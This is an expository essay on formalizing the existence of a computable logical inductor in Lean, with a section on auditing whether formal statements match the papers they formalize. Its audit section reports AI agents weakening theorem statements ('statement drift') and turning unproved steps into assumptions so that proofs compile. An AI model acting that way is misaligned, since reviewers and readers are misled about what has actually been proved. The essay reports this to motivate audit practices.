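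A deductive process is a computable sequence D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ … of finite sets of sentences. For example, Dₙ could consist of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true.

A belief state assigns rational prices between 0 and 1 to finitely many sentences, and 0 to all others. It can be formalized as a function from sentences to prices or as a finite list of the nonzero prices, and the choice affects what "computable" means. Suppose sentence number t has price 1/2 on day n if program n halts after exactly t steps, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute any single price, and each day has at most one nonzero price. But no program can compute the list of nonzero prices from n, because the list is empty exactly when program n never halts. The construction by Garrabrant and colleagues produces the whole list each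 day, so the formal theorem should state that a single program outputs this list for every day.

### Trading strategies as expressions

On day n, a trader sees all prices through that day and decides how many shares to buy or sell. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives traders the type ℕ → (Prop → [0,1]) → (Prop → ℚ). A function of this type maps a day and a set of prices to a rational number of shares for each sentence. The type is easy to read, but it has uncountably many elements and so has no encoding.

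The type above also allows traders to react abruptly to prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise makes money at every possible price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to react continuously to prices. But if [0,1] means the real interval, adding that requirement to the type would prevent traders from reacting to prices at all, because a continuous function from real prices to rational numbers is constant.

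Garrabrant and colleagues instead define a strategy as a finite expression. In Lean, it could look like this:

```lean
inductive Feature
  | price (φ : Sentence) (day : ℕ)
  | const (q : ℚ)
  | var   (i : ℕ)            -- the value of line i
  | add   (a b : Feature)
  | mul   (a b : Feature)
  | max   (a b : Feature)
  | recip (a : Feature)      -- 1 / max(1, a)

structure Strategy where
  lines  : List Feature
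  trades : List (Sentence × Feature)
```

Each entry in `trades` pairs a sentence with a formula for the number of shares to buy, where a negative number means selling. The cost follows from the prices, so the strategy doesn't need to store it. Every operation is continuous, including `recip`, which can't divide by zero. A short induction then proves that every feature is continuous.

The proof needs to evaluate features at real prices, which the fixed-point theorem applies to, and at rational prices, which the program calculates with. In Lean, a single evaluator for any ordered field could handle both.

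The `lines` let a trader name a value and reuse it. If each of thirty lines squares the line before, the last line contains more than a billion factors when written out in full. A trader with a polynomial time limit can write n such lines on day n, but can't write out the full product. Without `lines`, fewer traders would count as efficient and the theorem would be weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues use named values for traders whose decisions depend on their own earlier trades.

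These are the types and conditions for the main objects:

| Object | Type | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive process | `ℕ → List Sentence` | `Computable`, and each list contains the one before |
| Prices | `ℕ → List (Sentence × ℚ)` | `Computable`, with values from 0 to 1 |
| Trader | `ℕ → Strategy` | polynomial time in the day number |
| World | `Atom → Bool` | none |

Worlds are uncountable and have no encoding, but no program receives a world as input. Lean finds encodings for pairs and lists automatically. For `Feature`, somebody would have to build an encoding, as Carneiro did for `Code`.

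### What counts as exploiting a market

A trader's worth on day n in a given world is the cash it has received, minus what it has paid, plus one dollar for each share it holds in a sentence true in that world. Shares it has sold count as negative holdings. A trader exploits the market if its worth has a lower bound but no upper bound over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9, the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, so it exploits the market.

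This definition is so strict that even a market whose prices are always correct can fail it. Suppose the atoms a₁, a₂, a₃, … are all false, the process releases "not aᵢ" on day 2ⁱ, and the market prices every true sentence at 1 and every false one at 0. On each day n, a trader buys one share of aₙ at price 0. By day 1,000 the process has refuted only the first nine atoms, so there is a plausible world where the other 991 shares pay a dollar each. The trader's worth is never negative and has no upper bound, so it exploits the market even though its shares will never pay anything. A formalizer who measured worth only in the true world would get a different theorem.

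### The theorem in Lean

With suitable definitions of the smaller parts, the theorem could read:

```lean
def Exploits (T : ℕ → Strategy) (P : ℕ → BeliefState)
    (D : ℕ → List Sentence) : Prop :=
  let s := {x : ℚ | ∃ n W, Plausible W (D n) ∧ x = worth T P W n}
  BddBelow s ∧ ¬BddAbove s

def LogicalInductor (P : ℕ → BeliefState) (D : ℕ → List Sentence) : Prop :=
  ∀ T : ℕ → Strategy, PolyTime T → (∀ n, (T n).rank ≤ n) → ¬Exploits T P D

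theorem inductor_exists (D : ℕ → List Sentence)
    (hD : Computable D) (hn : ∀ n, D n ⊆ D (n + 1)) :
  ∃ P : ℕ → BeliefState, Computable P ∧ ValidPrices P ∧ LogicalInductor P D
```

The rank of a strategy is the latest day whose prices it mentions. Without the condition on ranks, the theorem would also have to cover traders that can use future prices, and the proof doesn't cover them. One could instead give each day its own type of strategies, but `Computable` requires a fixed output type.

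`PolyTime T` means that some machine writes out the strategy `T n` in a number of steps polynomial in `n`. Carneiro's encoding of lists grows too fast for this, so the definition needs a second encoding, which represents strategies as strings.

The theorem would be false without `hD`. Let A be a set of numbers that isn't limit computable, and let a process release aᵢ on day i if i is in A and "not aᵢ" otherwise. Prices that nobody can exploit must converge to 1 for the true atoms and 0 for the false ones. If the prices were computable, a program could guess each day whether i is in A by checking whether the price of aᵢ is above 1/2. Its guesses would settle on the right answer, so A would be limit computable, which is a contradiction.

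The uniform version promises a single program that turns any program for a deductive process into a program for the prices:

```lean
theorem uniform_inductor :
  ∃ F : Code → Code, Computable F ∧ ∀ c D, Computes c D →
    (∀ n, D n ⊆ D (n + 1)) →
      ∃ P, Computes (F c) P ∧ ValidPrices P ∧ LogicalInductor P D
```

`Computes c D` means that program c outputs D n on input n. `inductor_exists` allows a separate program for each process, so applying logical induction to a new process requires the uniform version, in which a single F takes the program for D as input. The construction provides this version because it only runs the program for D and uses its output. The proof would have to use partial functions, since F also receives programs that never halt.

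Mathlib's oracles offer another way to state the theorem. For every process D with growing lists, computable or not, some logical inductor is computable with D as an oracle. This version drops `hD` without contradicting the example above, because the program can query D.

### Finding one day's prices

The algorithm has three parts. The first, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, takes the earlier prices and a single strategy for today, and sets today's prices so that the strategy gains almost nothing in any world.

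The proof defines a map on prices for the sentences in the strategy. The map adds to each price the number of shares the strategy would buy at those prices, then replaces results below 0 by 0 and results above 1 by 1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that adding prices to numbers of shares is odd, but the map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the strategy buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells one only if its price is 0, so neither trade can make money in any world.

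Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to compute these prices, and they may be irrational. For example, if a trader buys 1/2 − p² shares of a single sentence φ when its price is p, the price stays the same only if p² = 1/2. The only fixed point is therefore 1/√2 (about 0.7071), which is irrational and so can't appear in any list of rational prices.

MarketMaker therefore accepts any rational prices at which the strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. It tries all candidates in some order. On day 5 the limit is 1/32, or about 0.031, and if we try the fractions with the smallest denominators first, the search goes like this:

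| Price of φ | Shares bought | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 | no |
| 1/3 | 0.389 | 0.259 | −0.130 | no |
| 2/3 | 0.056 | 0.019 | −0.037 | yes |

On day 10, the limit is below a thousandth of a dollar, and the first fraction that passes is 12/17.

The search always ends. No possible gain is above 0 at the fixed point, and the gains depend continuously on the prices, so every gain is below 2⁻ⁿ at some rational prices near it. Each test is finite because the gain depends only on the truth values of the sentences traded, so a strategy with k sentences requires at most 2ᵏ checks. The calculations are exact because all the numbers are rational. In Lean, this is an unbounded search over a test that always halts, and we need Brouwer's theorem only to prove that the search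 succeeds.

One definition needs a small change. Garrabrant and colleagues price only the sentences whose coefficient in the strategy isn't identically zero, but they compute this set by collecting the sentences that appear in the expression. These sets can differ, for example if a strategy buys φ* − φ* shares of φ, where φ* is the price of φ. A formal version can price every sentence listed in `trades`, and the rest of the proof still works.

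### Keeping traders within a budget

A market has to resist infinitely many traders, but MarketMaker handles only one strategy per day. The natural solution is to add the traders together, but then one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited profits. Budgeter, the second part of the algorithm, prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars and scaling down its trades so that its worth never falls below −b in any plausible world.

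Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has already lost 40 cents in one plausible world, and today's trade would lose another $1.20 there. The trader has only 60 cents left in that world, so Budgeter halves the trade. If other plausible worlds required smaller trades, Budgeter would use the smallest. If earlier trades have already used up the whole budget in a plausible world, the trader has to stop trading.

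Budgeter is a program that takes an expression and returns a longer one. It runs before today's prices are known, because MarketMaker chooses them in response to the combined strategy. The scaling factor must therefore be a feature too, and the operation 1/max(1, a) can express it. In the example, it gives 1/max(1, 1.2/0.6) = 1/2.

Computing the factor requires knowing which worlds are plausible. There are uncountably many plausible worlds, but only the atoms in Dₙ and in the trader's strategies matter, so a truth table is enough. The formal proof has to show that the minimum over the table's rows equals the minimum over all plausible worlds.

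The formula is undefined if the deductive process releases a contradiction, because no world is then plausible and the formula takes the minimum over an empty set. Garrabrant and colleagues don't require processes to be consistent, so a formal definition has to cover this case, for instance by stopping all trades. The theorem still holds because only finitely many days have plausible worlds, and no trader can make unlimited profits on those days.

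### Listing the traders

The third part, TradingFirm, combines all the efficient traders into one, so it needs a computable list that contains all of them. No program can decide whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm can't build the list by testing programs.

Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs (M, f) of a Turing machine M and a polynomial f. On day n, the trader for each pair runs M on n for f(n) steps. If M has produced a valid strategy by then, the trader uses it, and otherwise it does nothing that day. A machine that needs 3n² steps doesn't finish in time when paired with n², but it works every day when paired with 3n², so every efficient trader appears at least once.

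The paper also notes that every trader on this list is efficient. Proving that formally would require a universal machine with polynomial overhead, but the theorem needs only a computable list of always-halting traders that includes every efficient trader.

This suggests a shortcut in Lean. Polynomial-time functions are all primitive recursive, and the primitive recursive functions are easy to list because they are the ones Carneiro's codes can express without unbounded search. They always halt, so they don't need a time limit. One could first prove in Mathlib, without mentioning Turing machines, that no primitive recursive trader exploits the market. The original theorem would then follow from a lemma that polynomial-time functions are primitive recursive. The AI-generated proof about Mathlib's Turing machines already shows that a single machine step is primitive recursive, and a polynomial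 bound turns the whole run into a loop of known length. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework also works with limits other than polynomial time, and that changing the limit can give smarter or faster inductors.

However, the list can't include every computable trader. For any computable prices for Peano arithmetic, let φₙ be a sentence provably equivalent to "φₙ costs less than 50 cents on day n". A computable trader can run the price program to find that price in advance. If the price is below 50 cents, φₙ is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise, φₙ is false and the trader sells one. Either way, it gains at least 50 cents once the process settles φₙ. It trades again only after that, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk, and it exploits the market. An efficient trader can't do this because it doesn't have time to run the price program.

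### Turning an infinite sum into a finite one

TradingFirm doesn't know what budget each trader needs, so it tries all of them. It gives trader number k with budget b the weight 2^−(k+b) and adds up the results for all k and b. If we write $B_n^{k,b}$ for what Budgeter returns on day n for trader k with budget b, the firm's strategy is

$$F_n=\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-(k+b)}\,B_n^{k,b}.$$

This sum has infinitely many terms, but a program has to output a finite expression. Making the sum finite takes two steps. First, the construction prevents trader k from trading before day k, so only the first n traders matter on day n. A trader that exploits the market still does so without its trades before day k.

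Second, a large enough budget never restricts a trader. Prices lie between 0 and 1, so a program can compute a limit on the size of any trade from its expression. The trader from the earlier example buys 1/2 − p² shares, and bounding each term separately gives at most 3/2 shares in either direction. The shares and the payment for them each contribute at most $1.50 to a loss, so the trader can't lose more than $3 on its first day. Budgets of $4, $5, $6 and so on therefore leave the trade unchanged, and the corresponding factors of 2⁻ᵇ add up to 1/8. The infinite sum over budgets becomes four terms, one each for $1, $2 and $3 and one for all larger budgets.

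The finite expression differs from the infinite sum but has the same value at all prices, so a formal proof has to compare the values of expressions rather than the expressions themselves.

### The whole algorithm

Each day, TradingFirm builds its strategy from the earlier prices, and MarketMaker finds prices at which that strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result LIA, for "logical induction algorithm":

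$$\mathrm{LIA}_n=\mathrm{MarketMaker}_n\big(\mathrm{TradingFirm}_n(\mathrm{LIA}_{\le n-1}),\ \mathrm{LIA}_{\le n-1}\big).$$

In every world, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … over all days, which is less than a dollar. It never loses more than $2, because its share of each trader's budget is b·2^−(k+b), and these shares add up to $2. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Its worth would have a lower bound but no upper bound. Because of the lower bound, some budget b would never restrict it. The firm holds a fixed fraction of this trader's trades, and everything else it holds loses at most $2. The firm's worth would therefore have no upper bound, which contradicts the one-dollar limit on its gains.

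Efficient traders can make money from a logical inductor, but the same numbers give an explicit limit on how much each can make. Trader number k with budget b is always worth less than 3·2^(k+b) dollars in every plausible world, so trader number 10 with a budget of $5 stays below $98,304.

Proving `Computable P` in Lean requires showing that MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm are computable functions on lists and expressions. The recursion is easy, because Mathlib has a lemma for sequences in which each value depends on the list of all earlier ones. Only Budgeter uses the deductive process. MarketMaker doesn't need it, because it limits the market's losses in all worlds, plausible or not.

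### Without the word "computable"

If the theorem promised only that suitable prices exist, much of this work would disappear:

| Step | Prices that merely exist | Computable prices |
|---|---|---|
| One day's prices | an exact fixed point, chosen by the axiom of choice | a search for rational prices within 2⁻ⁿ |
| List of traders | any countable set has a list | machines with time limits |
| Sum over budgets | an infinite series | a finite expression with the same values |
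| Plausible worlds | a minimum over all of them | a truth table |
| Deductive process | any growing sequence | a program |

Without the computability requirement, the result would still cover every computable trader, since there are only countably many, and it would also apply to processes that no program can generate. But we could not conclude anything from it about what a program can believe. The proof would still need the fixed-point theorem, because the true prices aren't good enough. If a formalizer also mistakenly measured worth only in the true world, the theorem would be trivial, since no trade at the true prices gains or loses anything.

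The theorem is about each day's prices, not their limits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges, to 1 if the theory proves the sentence and to 0 if the theory refutes it. The limits are therefore limit computable, in the sense of Wyeth and colleagues. For Peano arithmetic, no program can approximate all of these limits to within 1/4. If one could, there would be a sentence φ provably equivalent to "the program's estimate for φ is below 1/2". If the estimate were below 1/2, φ would be provable and its limit would be 1. If not, φ would be refutable and its limit would be 0. In both cases, the estimate would be off by more than 1/4.

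A program also cannot compute how long it will take for the price of a provable sentence to get close to 1. If it could, we could decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the computed deadline when the price is still too low. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. A claim that the rate of convergence is computable would therefore be false for every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. The paper gives no running time for LIA, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

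### What libraries already contain

Isabelle's analysis library has a proof of Brouwer's theorem, and another exists in Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. Mathlib and CSLib define polynomial time. Mathlib also has first-order formulas, but the existence theorem needs only sentences built from atoms, which take a few lines to define.

To apply the theorem to Peano arithmetic, someone would have to supply a process that releases its theorems. Duclaux and colleagues have already built most of this in Lean, with their proof system S. The released sentences must also include the logical axioms for quantifiers, since a world treats each quantified sentence as an atom and could otherwise make "every number is even" true and "3 is even" false.

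The remaining work is specific to logical induction: the type of features, its two encodings, the bounds on trades, and the proofs that the three parts of the algorithm are `Computable`. Those proofs would have to cover rational arithmetic, truth tables and programs that rewrite expressions, without the tactic that Mathlib's users have requested. A formalization in Rocq wouldn't need these proofs because Rocq's logic is constructive, and with the primitive recursive traders it wouldn't need a machine model either.

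*Logical induction in Python* implements the algorithm directly as ordinary code, putting simplicity before speed. In one of its examples, after the first update, the sentence "the sky is blue" has price 1 and "the sky is blue | the sky is green" has price 0. If the bar means "or", these prices are incoherent, but they don't show that the program is wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still one after its prices are altered on finitely many days, so only a proof about the program, and no finite run, can show whether it satisfies the logical induction criterion.

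Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof that a computable logical inductor exists. *what comes with cheap math* describes a related, ongoing project with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. The post's author asks Claude to verify all the results in Lean, and thinks there is a fairly good chance that some of them are real. The author hasn't read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements, and instead asks AI whether they match the English versions.

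## Checking that a formal statement says what the paper says

If a Lean proof compiles, its formal theorem is true, but that theorem may not match the paper's claim about logical inductors. The formalizer may have dropped the word `Computable`, measured a trader's worth only in the true world, or added the hardest step as an assumption. Lean's kernel would accept all three because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

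### Why this matters more with AI-written proofs

People who write a formal proof by hand work with its definitions for months and tend to notice when a definition is wrong. AI systems now write long proofs that nobody reads in full. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), for example, Anthropic's Claude wrote the Lean code and the human authors reviewed the statements.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted. One paper's stated main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed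 that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader could easily assume it did.

AI agents may also change a statement in ways that make it easier to prove. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "statement drift" in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about which claims a verifier can check by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. These claims include every true claim that a program halts.

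The proof includes a lemma that certain matrices, called projectors, exist close to a given measurement. The agents' first version allowed the projectors to act on an unrelated one-dimensional space, which made the lemma trivial. Elsewhere, the paper proves that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix expression. An early draft defined the sum as that expression, which left nothing to prove. Both versions compiled. Later steps exposed the first mistake because they relied on the projectors being close to the measurement. No later steps depend on the top theorem, so a mistake in its statement could go unnoticed.

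Even when a formal statement matches the paper's, proving it doesn't confirm the paper's own argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this proof in Lean, it wrote a correct proof instead.

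They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up in finite time. To bound m derivatives of one function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code uses m + 5. Lean therefore confirms the theorem but not the paper's estimate. Similarly, a Lean proof that some ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable would not fix the gap in Leike and Hutter's printed proof.

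### Axiom audits

An axiom audit lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. It is especially good at finding unfinished proofs. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a proof, and every theorem that relies on it depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`. In April 2026, Lu and colleagues added a classical theorem with an unfinished proof to their library. Someone noticed `sorryAx` among its axioms, and the team removed the theorem the same day. They then restated the result as an explicit assumption and automated the audit.

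Auditing the axioms a theorem uses does not show whether its definitions are right. The misleading `IsComputable` counts every function as computable, and the theorem that proves this uses no axioms. Many correct theorems in Mathlib, by contrast, use all three standard axioms.

Assumptions also escape the audit, because a hypothesis isn't an axiom:

```lean
theorem easy_inductor (D : ℕ → List Sentence)
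    (h : ∃ P, Computable P ∧ LogicalInductor P D) :
  ∃ P, Computable P ∧ LogicalInductor P D := h
```

This theorem assumes its own conclusion. An early version of Lu and colleagues' main theorem did the same less visibly, by requiring an input that contained the conclusion as one of its fields. They later added an automatic check for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion.

The kernel itself can also have bugs, and Lean's developers fixed some in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announces a command that rechecks a project with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of consistency. But more kernels don't help if the statement is wrong. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a check of the 26 Lean files behind the site's mathematical claims. Six kernels accepted every file, yet thirteen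 of the site's statements claimed more than the files prove.

The same check showed that a theorem's list of axioms can change between Lean releases even when the file and the theorem's meaning stay the same. One theorem about even numbers depended on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on three, including choice, in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer release produced a different proof of a routine fact about equality.

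### Test lemmas

A test lemma proves that a definition holds for a particular object or that it fails for one. One lemma of each kind is enough to rule out a definition that is trivially true or trivially false. `IsComputable` would fail this test, because nobody could prove that even one function lacks the property.

In *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, 2026), the main theorems also test the definition of "universal". In a reversible Turing machine, each configuration has at most one predecessor, so one can run any computation backwards. Yokoyama proves in Lean that a universal machine of this kind exists with 3 states and 600 symbols, and that none exists with two states or fewer. Both theorems use the same definition of "universal", so together they show that some reversible machines satisfy it and others don't.

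These theorems can also reveal less obvious mistakes. The definition requires a computable encoding that turns any program and its input into a starting tape for the universal machine. Suppose a formalizer forgot the word "computable". Consider a machine with one state, whose only rule is to write a 1 and move right if the cell is blank. It halts when it reads a 1, because it has no rule for that case. An uncomputable encoding could turn every computation that never halts into a blank tape, and every one that halts into a tape that already contains its result as a row of 1s. This machine would then count as universal, and the theorem about two states would be false.

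Yokoyama uses two versions of the definition. The stricter one requires, among other things, that the decoder work for every way of writing down the final tape, including those with extra blanks at the end. The existence theorem uses the stricter version and the two-state theorem uses the weaker one, so both results hold under either.

Yokoyama also tested the formal machine model against step counts that Kenichi Morita had published for nine earlier machines. All the counts matched except one, which is 1,073 in Morita's work and 1,173 in the model. The published number is probably a misprint, because according to Morita's book another machine takes the same number of steps on that test, and the model gives 1,173 for that machine too. These tests don't prove that the formal definition matches Morita's, and Yokoyama prints it in full so that readers can compare the two.

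Similar tests are available for definitions in agent foundations:

| Definition | Should hold of | Should fail of |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | addition | the halting function |
| Lower semicomputable | h, the weighted sum over halting programs | 1 − h |
| Limit computable | whether a program halts on input 0 | whether it halts on every input |
| Reflective oracle | the oracle from the existence proof | an oracle that always answers 0 |
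| Logical inductor | the prices from LIA | a price of 50 cents for every sentence, every day |

In the last two rows, the positive test is the main theorem. The negative tests are much easier, so a formalizer can prove them first.

A proof that is too easy can also reveal a mistake in the formal statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes a prompt for auditing formal statements of difficult theorems with an AI system. The prompt suggests testing special cases of the definitions, and treats any simple proof or disproof of a theorem as a sign that the formal statement is wrong.

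### Expert audits

Test lemmas can't show that a definition is exactly right, so someone who knows the subject also has to read it. Lu and colleagues formalised a theorem about a referee who tests whether two provers' answers come from a polynomial of low degree. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the library, and the work took 63 days. One of the original paper's authors compared the top theorem with the published version. This expert and the team then reviewed every definition the theorem depends on, down to Lean's primitives.

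Such an audit is manageable because the experts can skip the proofs. The team put the theorem and its definitions in a single file, `Challenge.lean`, which imports only Mathlib and has `sorry` in place of the proof. A tool called the comparator then checks that the full library proves exactly this statement. Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate* recommends the same separation for entries in Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics introduced in the post *Palomar* on Terence Tao's blog What's new.

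The auditors also had to deal with errors in the paper. The published theorem's conditions allow its parameter k to be 0 when the polynomial's degree is 0. The error bound contains the factor k², so it would also be 0, and the theorem would imply exact agreement even for provers who sometimes fail the test, which is false. The formal version requires k > 0 and replaces the condition k ≥ md with k ≥ 400md, where m is the number of variables and d the degree bound. Like the version of Rice's theorem printed in Carneiro's paper, the published theorem had to be corrected before it could be proved in Lean.

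AI systems can help with audits, but *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing textbooks and papers, counts only human audits as a guarantee because AI reviewers may make the same mistakes as the AI systems that wrote the statements. This is a concern for the project on trust between logical inductors because its author relies on AI for this check. Human audits also need good records. *M2F* reports that experts checked all the textbook statements it used as proof targets and that none needed changes, but it has no separate count of audited statements because early runs didn't keep a log.

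### Coverage lists and lists of differences

Counting unfinished proofs is a poor way to measure how much of a paper is formalized. On April 29, 2026, only the main theorem in Lu and colleagues' library still contained an explicit `sorry`, but 114 of the 283 declarations on the project's list weren't fully formalized because their statements, proofs or dependencies were still unsettled. Agents could remove a `sorry` by turning the missing step into an assumption. When the team restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry`s rose from one to ten before falling to zero.

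A coverage list records what is still missing. Chien-Ping Lu's project on self-improving agents treats compilation, the axiom audit and coverage as three separate checks. Its list of open items also stores a fingerprint of the manuscript, which ties the list to one version of the text. The Lean code includes a proof that an agent choosing among N candidate rules needs to ask its teacher at most N − 1 questions, but the complete version of the more efficient method for parity rules is still on the list.

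*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that automates part of this work. It retrieves a short list of Lean declarations that might match a claim in a paper, and a language model judges whether any of them does.

A result on the coverage list can still be stated differently in Lean than in the paper. Mayer (2026) addresses this in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* with a published list of differences. The paper compares two ways to describe a long word briefly. A zipline program builds the word by interleaving shorter pieces, so abc, AB and 1234 give aA1bB2c. An arithmetic repetition system copies letters from evenly spaced positions to later ones.

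Vanessa Kosoy introduced zipline programs and repetition systems while looking for efficient ways to predict sequences, using measures that resemble Kolmogorov complexity but are easier to compute with. Let ZLC(x) be the size of the smallest zipline program for a word x, and ARC(x) the size of the smallest repetition system. Kosoy proved that ARC(x) = O(n^(1/3) · ZLC(x)) for words of length n and asked whether this bound was the best possible. Mayer proves that ARC(x) is at most 2n^(1/4) · ZLC(x), and that no exponent below 1/4 would work.

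The README of Mayer's Lean repository gives the declarations for each numbered definition, theorem and proof step, and lists where their form differs from the text. For example, some Lean statements have explicit constants where the paper uses O-notation, which leaves a quantifier unwritten. A single constant has to work for all words, as in the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity.

The paper also states which results from other papers Lean has checked. Kosoy proved that ARC(x) is at most the size of the smallest synchronous zipline program for x, a restricted kind in which every copy of a piece has the same spacing between its letters. The Lean project includes a proof of this comparison. The other cited comparisons are hypotheses in the formal arguments that need them, so Lean has checked only what follows from them.

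AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code. OpenAI's Codex checked whether Claude's formalization was faithful to the text, and using another company's model may reduce the risk of shared mistakes. Mayer also compared the main definitions and the statements of the three main results with the text, so the evidence for the lesser statements is weaker than for the main theorems.

### Questions for a computability claim

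Five questions cover the choices that most often change the meaning of a computability claim:

- Which encoding does each type use, and can a program convert it to and from a standard one?
- Does one program handle every case, or may each case have its own?
- How does the statement represent real numbers, and does it require known precision or only convergence?
- Must an oracle answer every query, or may it be partial, as in Mathlib's `TuringDegree`?
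- Does the time bound count steps of a specific machine, and is it a function of the input's length or its value?
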